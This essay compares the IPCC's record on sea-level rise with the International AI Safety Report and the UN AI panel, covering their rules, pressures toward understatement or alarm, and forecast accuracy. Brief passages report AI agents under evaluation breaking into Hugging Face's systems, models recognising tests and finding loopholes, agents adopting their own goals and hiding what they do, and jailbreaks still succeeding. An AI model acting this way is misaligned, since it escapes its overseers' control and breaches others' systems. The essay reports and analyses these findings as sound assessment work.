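Sceptics accuse scientists of exaggerating for attention and funding, which would explain headlines like that one. Brysse and colleagues say such accusations became more frequent after the IPCC's 2007 report, although the evidence for human-caused warming had grown stronger.

The pressure is real, and it can push published estimates up even when no one exaggerates. Suppose ten equally careful teams estimate future sea-level rise, and their answers range from 30 to 75 cm, with an average of 50. The team that found 75 cm gets the front page. Other researchers then check that figure, and the estimates move back towards 50. The public sees an alarming claim followed by a retreat, although each team reported what it found. Something like this may have happened with the ice-cliff estimates.

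A panel that waits for the checks will avoid such mistakes. Schmidt defends assessments this way, writing that they lag the research by a few years but usually give a more robust summary. However, a panel that waits will also be late when the alarming result is right, as it was when Antarctic glaciers sped up after the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed.

Sceptics also quote Stephen Schneider's line about "scary scenarios". In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues print, Schneider first wrote that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". He added that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and that this requires public support and therefore media coverage. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He was complaining that sound-bite journalism leaves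 no time for all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

Schneider was describing interviews, so we can learn little from his words about an assessment that runs to hundreds of pages. But people also quote assessments in sound bites. When they quoted the 59 cm from the 2007 summary without its caveat, the danger looked smaller.

Schmidt considers whether scientists might understate the danger for strategic reasons. Some research suggests that fear is a poor way to get people to act on a slow problem, so scientists might play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful. He finds little evidence that they do. They would have to believe that hiding bad news works, and accept the damage to their credibility if anyone found out.

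### Evidence from words and research gaps

Bias could appear in the IPCC's language as well as in projections, but the average confidence of "medium" that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found there fits both explanations. Authors might choose "medium" because a stronger word feels immodest, or because they reserve stronger words for findings that several models support. Separating these motives would require comparing the confidence terms used for alarming and reassuring findings that rest on similar evidence.

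Gaps in the research raise the same difficulty. After DeConto and Pollard's paper, eight years passed before a second group published cliff-collapse projections with other ice-sheet models. A reluctance to study extremes could explain the delay, but so could the fact that nobody has observed the process directly, which is the reason Morlighem and colleagues give for the scarcity of such projections.

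New techniques can inherit these gaps. *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss* (Lin, 2026) describes an AI system that learned from ice-sheet simulations and projects up to 25 cm of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 under very high emissions. The simulations lack some processes, such as how ice cracks and how rivers and lakes beneath the ice sheet change, so the AI could not learn them. Lin says so openly, but anyone who quotes only the 25 cm will pass on the omission. This can happen without any dislike of drama on Lin's part.

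The gaps matter more for the distant future. Xinhua's *Antarctica offers 30-50 year window to plan for sea level rise* (2026) reports a *Nature* study that found models can reliably project Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise for 30 to 50 years, if they accurately reproduce today's ice loss. After that they become less reliable, partly because rapid retreat becomes more likely. A panel that relies on calculation will therefore make good projections for several decades but be weakest in the period when the worst outcomes could occur.

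### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different reactions to surprising results. If scientists fear drama, they will accept a reassuring surprise more readily than an equally well-supported alarming one. If they prefer what they can calculate, they will treat the two alike and be slow to accept either when no model supports it.

Counting accepted results would not settle the question. A hypothetical panel considers 20 alarming and 20 reassuring surprises. It accepts three-quarters of the results that come from a model and one-quarter of the rest, whether the news is good or bad. Most of the alarming results lack a model, as rapid ice loss did in 2007, so the panel would reject most of them even without any fear of drama.

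| | Alarming results accepted | Reassuring results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| With a model | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 |
| Without a model | 4 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The bottom row looks like fear of drama, but each row above it shows equal treatment. A panel might also ask for a model only when a result is alarming. In that case, the figures for results with a model would match, those for results without one would differ, and both explanations would be partly right.

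The known cases are too few to fill such a table, but they give some idea. In 2007 the IPCC left out faster ice flow, which was alarming and had no adequate model. In 1990 its forecast left out the cooling effect of airborne particles, which was reassuring and hard to model. In 2007 it included extra snowfall over the ice sheets, which was reassuring and came from a model. All three choices fit a preference for calculation. But in 2007 the IPCC also kept its rough figure for faster flow out of its own table, while including a constant speed that no model had produced. Schmidt's explanation accounts for more of the cases, but not for that choice.

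The IPCC's next report offers a better test, because its authors will have to weigh surprising results in both directions. Needell's finding that cliffs collapse faster than the models assumed and the doubled projection for Thwaites are alarming, while the evidence that cliffs stabilise is reassuring. Independent reviewers could rate each study's methods without seeing whether its result is alarming or reassuring, though specialists would probably recognise the work. If the IPCC authors then accept the reassuring studies but ask for more evidence on equally rated alarming ones, fear of drama becomes the better explanation.

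The answer affects what a panel should change. If its members fear looking alarmist, it can collect their estimates anonymously, so that nobody has to defend a high number alone. Anonymity would do little for members who believe that a process nobody has modelled should get no number. They would need a rule that every omitted process gets at least a rough estimate, including processes that would reduce the danger. Telling such a panel to be bolder could do harm, because it might adopt a claim like the 65 per cent chance of a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica, which the simulations never supported, and still leave out whatever nobody had modelled.

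## Do the same pressures act on AI risk panels?

Two international panels now assess the dangers of AI on behalf of governments. The IPCC's caution may have come partly from its procedures, which required authors to agree on a text, rely mostly on published research and go through the summary with governments line by line. The AI panels follow different rules, so these pressures may affect them less, and other pressures may push them towards alarm.

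### The two panels

The older panel produces the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Over 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a team of just over 30 wrote the text.

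The published list of those who nominated advisers for the second edition includes 29 countries, among them China, plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on it, although it took part at Bletchley. By the time of the second edition, its government had changed its tone. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke in 2023 of "the full spectrum of AI risk", with Vice President JD Vance, who told the 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. American scientists stayed involved, and the writers include researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, Bommasani among them.

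The newer panel is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, gave it 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. Over 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March and published a preliminary report in July. Their first full report is due in 2027.

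The two panels overlap, so if they reach the same conclusion, that is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio leads or co-leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the safety report.

### Who has the last word?

Under the rules for the first edition of the safety report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the wording. Countries' nominees comment on a near-final draft. If Bengio cannot reach agreement with them, he decides, and a nominee who still disagrees may have that noted in a footnote or an appendix. According to the second edition, its writers, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

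Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI control their own text. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments cannot change the text, but they can give their views when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly, up to twice a year.

Governments could have had more power over the UN's AI panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the report and approve it, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say over who joined it, but that richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

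Neither panel's text goes through the line-by-line government approval that the IPCC uses, so governments have one fewer way to soften it. However, that approval was not why the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out faster ice flow.

The UN panel is vaguer about disagreement than the safety report. The General Assembly set no rules of procedure, so the panel has to write its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report smooths over disagreements that the panel is supposed to document. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

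That objection matters most for extreme outcomes. If 37 members think a catastrophe very unlikely and three think it likely, a broad consensus can leave out the view of the three. But the same rule also lets members sign a stronger warning than they would have written themselves.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word on the text | Authors for the chapters, authors and governments together for the summary | The chair, with the writers | The 40 members |
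| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None, but countries' nominees advise | None, but the General Assembly can comment |
| Disagreement | Standard terms for uncertainty, or rival interpretations side by side | Footnote or appendix for advisers who dissent | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |
| New edition | Every six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with shorter briefs in between |
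| Sources without peer review | Allowed under special rules | Allowed if of high quality | Cites preprints and company publications |

Governments limited the UN panel to non-military matters in the resolution, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological danger in the military domain. The panel states this openly, but a reader who takes the report as an assessment of AI as a whole will underestimate the danger, much like people who quoted the 2007 sea-level table without its heading.

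### The workshop's diagnosis

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants liked the idea of a body similar to the IPCC that would combine the results of separate risk models. But they thought the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted conservative estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. The paper concludes that an AI body "would face similar pressures", because AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present the risks of their systems conservatively.

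The paper asserts that the same pressures act on AI risk panels but doesn't test this. Supporting the claim would require comparing drafts with final texts, interviewing panel members or checking AI assessments against later events. Malcolm Murray, a co-author, led a chapter of the 2026 safety report, but the paper doesn't draw on what he saw there.

The analogy with climate is also weaker than it sounds. The IPCC understated sea-level rise for a time, but its temperature projections mostly held up, and the summary it approved in 2007 was more alarming about ice than the draft. The workshop paper blames governments for understatement in climate science and companies for understatement in AI. The IPCC cannot publish its summary until governments agree to it, but neither AI panel needs companies' agreement, so any influence companies have must come in some other way.

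### How companies could soften a report

Pressure can reach a panel through its membership. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, asked the UN to include experts who could speak for "pro-innovation approaches" to governing AI. Oweke counts four members of the UN panel whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, some of which are accused of having suppressed employees' unfavourable research. Four of the 40 members could not impose a text, but their objections may be enough to weaken a sentence if the panel looks for wording that nearly everyone can accept.

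Companies can also comment on drafts. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 safety report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Civil society groups reviewed it too, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

The third route matters more, because companies control much of the evidence. The UN panel writes that developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Climate scientists have less of this problem, since oil companies don't own the satellites that measure the sea. Jackson and colleagues add that a developer who reveals a danger before fixing it may face legal trouble or damage to its reputation, so without protection it has strong reasons to keep quiet.

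A panel can therefore be fearless and still produce a report that is too mild, because the worst findings never reach it. Such a panel gives full weight to the evidence it has, so it is not understating the danger in the strict sense. It would do so only if it knew that companies had filtered the evidence and did not warn readers, and the UN panel does warn them.

Funding may also influence the panels. Britain owns the copyright to the safety report and provides part of its secretariat through its AI Security Institute. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, support the UN panel. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel has published neither the amounts nor its members' declarations of interests, although the Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts. They say this is not evidence of capture.

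It is also unclear what the governments funding the safety report would want from it. In a foreword, Britain's AI minister hopes that it will help to "build trust, enable adoption", and a milder report would suit that aim. But the institute that helps to run the report exists to study the dangers of AI, and would look more necessary if the report were more alarming.

### Does warning about AI damage a reputation?

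In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, AI researchers who imagined warning the public worried more about criticism when the danger was severe but unlikely. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known AI researchers, makes this kind of criticism in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He describes warnings of human extinction as "fear mongering" and says some scenarios draw more on science fiction than on science. A junior researcher who reads this might well keep her worries to herself.

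But the people who warn are just as prominent. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, are senior advisers to the safety report, and Bengio is its chair. Hansen had less public support from colleagues when he testified in the 1980s. Agreeing with a warning is easier when the field's most honoured scientists have already made it. The safety report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, which spreads the blame if a warning proves false.

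AI panels also face a kind of criticism that has no close counterpart in climate science. Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel gave too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to the inequalities and scattered harms that existing AI systems cause. A panel member may therefore worry that people like Ng will find her alarmist and that people who study discrimination will think she is distracted by science fiction. Both worries discourage her from stressing catastrophe, but the second would also encourage her to say more about present harms.

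### Evidence that arrives late or not at all

Both panels write about an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. These two risks are close to Type 1 and Type 2 errors, and the panels tell readers about both.

Outdated evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for sea level, even though the AI panels report far more often. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a measurement one year old is between three and eight times too low. The annual rise in sea level has grown by at most 0.09 mm each year. After seven years, an IPCC figure for the current rate would be too low by at most about 0.6 mm, roughly a sixth of the total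 of nearly 4 mm.

The panel can correct for most of this by publishing the trend next to the latest measurement, as it did, although the trend may stop. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a system can complete.

The AI panels are freer to use new research than the IPCC was in 2007. Because the field moves so fast, the safety report's rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, as long as they are of high quality. This can also make it easier for weak studies to get in, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

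Dangers that nobody can measure pose a harder problem. The UN panel lists the malicious use of biological and chemical technology by non-state groups among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This is honest, but a hurried reader may remember the numbers elsewhere in the report and forget a danger that has no number.

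Jackson and colleagues describe how the same gap affects calculated estimates. Risk models can cover only some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, so their totals may be lower bounds. If ten unrelated kinds of disaster each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, a model that includes three of them will give a total risk of about 3 per cent, when the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10 per cent.

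A similar error can occur within a single scenario. If an attacker needs AI to help with two steps, and the chance that it can is 10 per cent for each, a model that treats the steps as independent gives a 1 per cent chance that AI can help with both. But AI capabilities tend to improve together, as Jackson and colleagues point out. If a system good enough for one step is always good enough for the other, the chance that AI can help with both is 10 per cent.

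Calculation can also overstate risk. A modeller who is unsure about each of five steps may choose a slightly high figure every time, to be safe. If each true probability is 40 per cent and she enters 50, the calculated chance that all five succeed is 3.1 per cent instead of 1.0, about three times the true figure. Jackson and colleagues say that cautious, upper-bound assumptions may be right when a regulator wants to set a limit on risk. A government that took the result for a best estimate would overestimate the danger.

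Nobody can yet check which error is larger, because the catastrophes in these models have not happened. The IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection, by contrast, can now be compared with thirty years of measurements.

The safety report has shifted from everyday harms toward risks that are harder to measure, which suggests that AI panels do not simply leave such risks out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them as separate topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. In the foreword, Bengio gives the high uncertainty about these risks as one reason why analyzing them carefully is especially valuable. The 2026 edition also drew on newly commissioned scenarios and forecasts for the years up to 2030.

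### Who gains from alarm?

Ng's letter lists reasons to exaggerate the danger of AI:

- large companies can push governments to place heavy rules on competitors, including those that release their models openly;
- founders can impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot;
- frightening claims are a cheap way to get attention;
- a company or politician can pose as the saviour who will make AI safe;
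- firms that help others to comply with regulations gain when there are more regulations.

Ng also describes how people can drift into stronger warnings. They make a mild one, get attention or praise, make a stronger one, and then keep going because they want to stay consistent. Ng says he has seen people do this, but names nobody. He offers one example of a conflict of interest, involving a backer of a proposed Californian safety law. He admits that motives are hard to guess and prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also discloses that he strongly supports open-source AI, which he believes the regulations would hurt.

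His account seems to contradict the workshop paper's, since Jackson and colleagues think companies gain by playing danger down and Ng thinks they gain by playing it up. Both can be right about the same company, because talk about how powerful AI will become may attract investors, while admitting that the current product has a dangerous flaw may drive away customers and invite lawsuits. If so, a panel that relies on companies would hear too much about distant dangers and too little about present faults. This is only a conjecture, but it would be a mistake to look for bias in only one direction.

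The safety report shows how much a panel may have to rely on AI companies. Its finding that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks draws on the companies' security analyses. A company may want to show that its systems are powerful and its security team alert, or to hide how often attackers succeed. The panel cannot easily correct for either motive without its own data.

### Headlines and chairs who warn

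The UN panel promised a "balanced" report, which it defined as one without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. On the day of publication, The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Standard chose a more even-handed headline, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Two headlines are too few to judge the press as a whole, but the first shows how coverage can turn a report about benefits and risks into one about catastrophe. In 2007, newspapers made the opposite mistake with the IPCC and told readers that the worst case had shrunk.

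The panel itself gave journalists some encouragement. In the press release for its report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio says science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities grow, and Ressa says the risks "to our species" are too high.

Bengio's sentence sounds more alarming than it is. Scientists cannot guarantee safety whether the chance of catastrophe is one in five or one in a million, so a government can learn from the sentence that proof of safety is missing, but not how likely catastrophe is. Ressa goes further and judges the risk to be too high.

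Tucker and colleagues point out that the prominence of catastrophic risk in the report matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They ask the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, but do not doubt anyone's integrity. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation that would probably find it easier to raise money if concern about AI were wider. No evidence suggests that this changed the text.

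Who chooses to work on AI risk may matter more than money. Several writers of the 2026 safety report work for organisations set up to study or reduce the risks of AI, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research, and people who think those risks negligible rarely choose such jobs. Much the same is true of any specialist field, and Huw Price's advice to defer to insiders ran into this problem with cold fusion. The safety report's organisers partly offset it by including known critics of AI hype, such as the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor, as a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, as a senior adviser.

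### Speed and the power of a chair

The AI panels can warn faster than the IPCC, which makes them less likely to miss a recent danger but more likely to draw too much from one event. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the brief an "advance unedited version", timed for a gathering of world leaders. Oweke had already noted that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

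The panel issued its warning quickly, much like NASA's hurried ozone warning in 1992, but it qualified its claims more carefully. Its brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. The press release is less cautious, saying that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling". If later incidents are minor, critics will quote that phrase and leave out the qualifications, but the panel will have a chance to correct itself within a year.

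The safety report also concentrates power in its chair, who has the final say, while hundreds of authors share the IPCC's decisions. Sharing decisions makes it hard for one person to push the text far, but easy for a group to trim an unusual view. The safety report's chair can keep an alarming possibility in the text when most advisers would rather drop it. He can also give it more room than the evidence deserves, with the advisers' objections recorded in a footnote. With Bengio as chair, that power is more likely to produce overstatement than understatement, but the rules would give the same power to a successor who thought the danger small.

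## Have AI assessments run low so far?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. It is harder to tell whether forecasts of harm from AI have also been too low, because the worst harms have not happened and many of the forecasts run until 2030 or beyond. The two AI panels rarely give numerical forecasts of either capabilities or harm. They mostly describe current systems, and some of their descriptions have gone out of date within months.

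### Forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on hard tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

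| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

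A forecaster who gives an event a 10 per cent chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. But four results together cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3 per cent chance of all four, and the specialists' at most 8.6 per cent. Both groups were badly surprised, but the same advance in language models lies behind all four results, so this is closer to one surprise than four.

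The same people expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60. The forecasters' errors on both AI and climate technology were reassuring, because faster AI brings its dangers closer and expensive hydrogen makes emissions harder to cut, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

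Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
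| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32 per cent by end of 2026, more than most expected | 94 per cent by September 2026 | Low |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by end of 2026, well above average | 53 per cent by end of 2025 | Low |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 | Low |
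| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4 per cent by end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent | Low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Low |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 | Low |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most: none yet | None yet | Right |

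Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he has argued since March 2025 that AI might match human abilities in general by 2030, so he had a reason to notice forecasts that underestimated progress. His results also overlap with the tournament's, because several come from a second panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. But anyone can check the outcomes, and he includes his own wrong forecasts.

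### Why they were too low

Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty about the trend and doesn't cite fear of looking alarmist. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. His forecasts were therefore too low, but they were a reasonable response to the evidence and did not understate it.

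His second reason is a mistake about arithmetic. If a score keeps doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same step as a rise from 10 to 20. Suppose a score stands at 2 per cent and doubles every six months. After two years it will be 32 per cent. A forecaster who sees the first rise of two points and adds two more every six months will predict 10 per cent. This is understatement in the strict sense, because she gave too little weight to evidence for a higher figure, but it came from misreading the curve.

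The tournament suggests a third reason. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Expecting little change is usually a good strategy, but it fails when a quantity grows as fast as AI's test scores did.

### Forecasts that ran too high

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. It is a weak source, since it names no author and uses AI models to check its grades, but its examples are well known. Five of its twelve predictions have come due, and four of those failed because they were too early. Elon Musk, for example, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, which came true,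 was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for dire warnings about AI, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 per cent chance.

The oldest failed prediction is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023. His prediction was about skill, but the website's grade was based on employment, so the case mainly shows that a profession can grow while machines get better at its work. Still, a hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of staff. He is now a senior adviser to the safety report, which is a reason not to assume that its advisers err only towards caution.

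The four failures out of five may partly reflect selection, since a collection of loud predictions will contain many extreme ones, just as a collection of surprised experts will contain many who expected slow progress. Todd is fairer to both sides when he suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18. By that rule, a promise can take three times as long as stated, which is more than a slight error but smaller than many of the errors in the other direction.

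Even the most aggressive forecasts have a mixed record. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed the scenario described. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

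### What the panels wrote about loss of control

Nobody can score the panels this way, because for loss of control there is no test result to compare their judgments with. A reader has to compare the panels' successive assessments with each other and with later events.

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), AI experts broadly agreed that existing systems posed "no significant loss of control risk", because their abilities were limited. AI agents, which can plan and act by themselves, still had very limited abilities. Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted "modest advancement" since then in the abilities an AI system would need to undermine human control, and said that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly".

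| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, interim report | No significant risk from current systems | Modest advances by January 2025 |
| January 2025, first full edition | Current systems lack the abilities needed | By early 2026, models more often recognised tests and found loopholes in them |
| February 2026, second edition | Current systems lack the abilities needed, but are improving in relevant areas | The summer's incident |
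| July 2026, UN panel | Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | The September brief repeated the judgement |
| September 2026, UN panel | No assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today | Too early to tell |

In the summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI carried out a break-in. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in its September brief that stopping them gave no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control. Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks. Bengio chaired the earlier panel and co-chairs the UN one, so a change in leadership does not explain the difference.

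Part of the difference comes from how the two texts define loss of control. The February text defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". People regained control in the summer, so the incident does not contradict the February statement. The September brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is a much lower bar, since an agent that people stop nine times out of ten would meet it. Anyone who compares the two statements without the definitions will think the danger grew more in seven months than the panels claimed.

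The February wording has its own fault, though. In the same summary, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Tests that can miss a capability can't establish that systems lack it, so "have not been shown to have" would have fitted the evidence better than "lack". Agents still made basic errors in long pieces of work, which gave the flat statement some other support. Even so, it reassured readers more than the rest of the page justified, and so mildly understated the danger.

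Later documents also repeat firm negative findings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of research goals published in June 2025, quotes the January edition's statement that there is "broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities, and adds that evidence of those capabilities was growing. By then the statement was five months old, and "current" referred to different systems.

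The texts of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could equally be too strong. In its brief, the panel's default interpretation of the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which ordinary security could fix. The panel also finds that training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, which would be far more serious. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, although the panel says it is not an isolated observation. In July, the panel warned in the summary of its first report that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act. No later event could prove this warning too strong, because a government that acts in time will never find out whether waiting would have been too late.

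Some of the safety report's warnings are also hard to prove wrong. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the models may never have been dangerous enough. The update also reports that attackers who try to trick models into ignoring their instructions were succeeding less often, although they still got through about half the time when given ten attempts.

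### The pace of progress

The panels' statements about speed are easier to check, and they went out of date quickly. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They drew on evidence from before December 2025. By Todd's account, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time in April. Task length had therefore grown sixfold in about five months, whereas doubling every four months would have increased it less than two and a half times. Either progress had sped up or the two figures rest on different measurements. Bengio and colleagues described their evidence accurately, but a minister who read their statement in April as a description of current AI would have been far out of date.

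Bengio and colleagues were more careful about the future. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or "accelerate dramatically". The range contains what has happened since, so the safety report did not repeat the IPCC's 2007 omission. But almost any outcome would fall within so wide a range, so it gives little help in deciding how much to prepare for.

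The edition's scenarios and forecasts are more concrete. The OECD's four scenarios range from stagnation to acceleration. The writers developed the capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, and these are an improvement because anyone can score them later. But they may also underestimate the pace of progress, as forecasters have in the institute's own results.

The February summary has held up on jobs. It reported no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations such as writing. In October, Todd also found no large effect on employment.

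### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Panels write by agreement, so it helps to know what experts say individually. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries for MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030.

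The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 12 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, and 21.5 per cent if they carried on as they were. The term covers abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system pursuing its own goals.

For the other survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers named existential risk. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

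| | Saeri and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | From September 2025 | June and July 2024 |
| Who | 272 specialists in AI risks | 4,260 authors of AI papers |
| Question | How likely is each level of harm? | What one thing worries you most? |
| Finding | 12 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, with precautions | 3.4 per cent name existential risk |

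The 12 per cent is a probability and the 3.4 per cent is a share of people, so the same group of researchers could produce both results. For example, 100 researchers could all believe that AI has a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while 97 of them worry most about something they consider nearly certain, such as a flood of false information, and three worry most about extinction.

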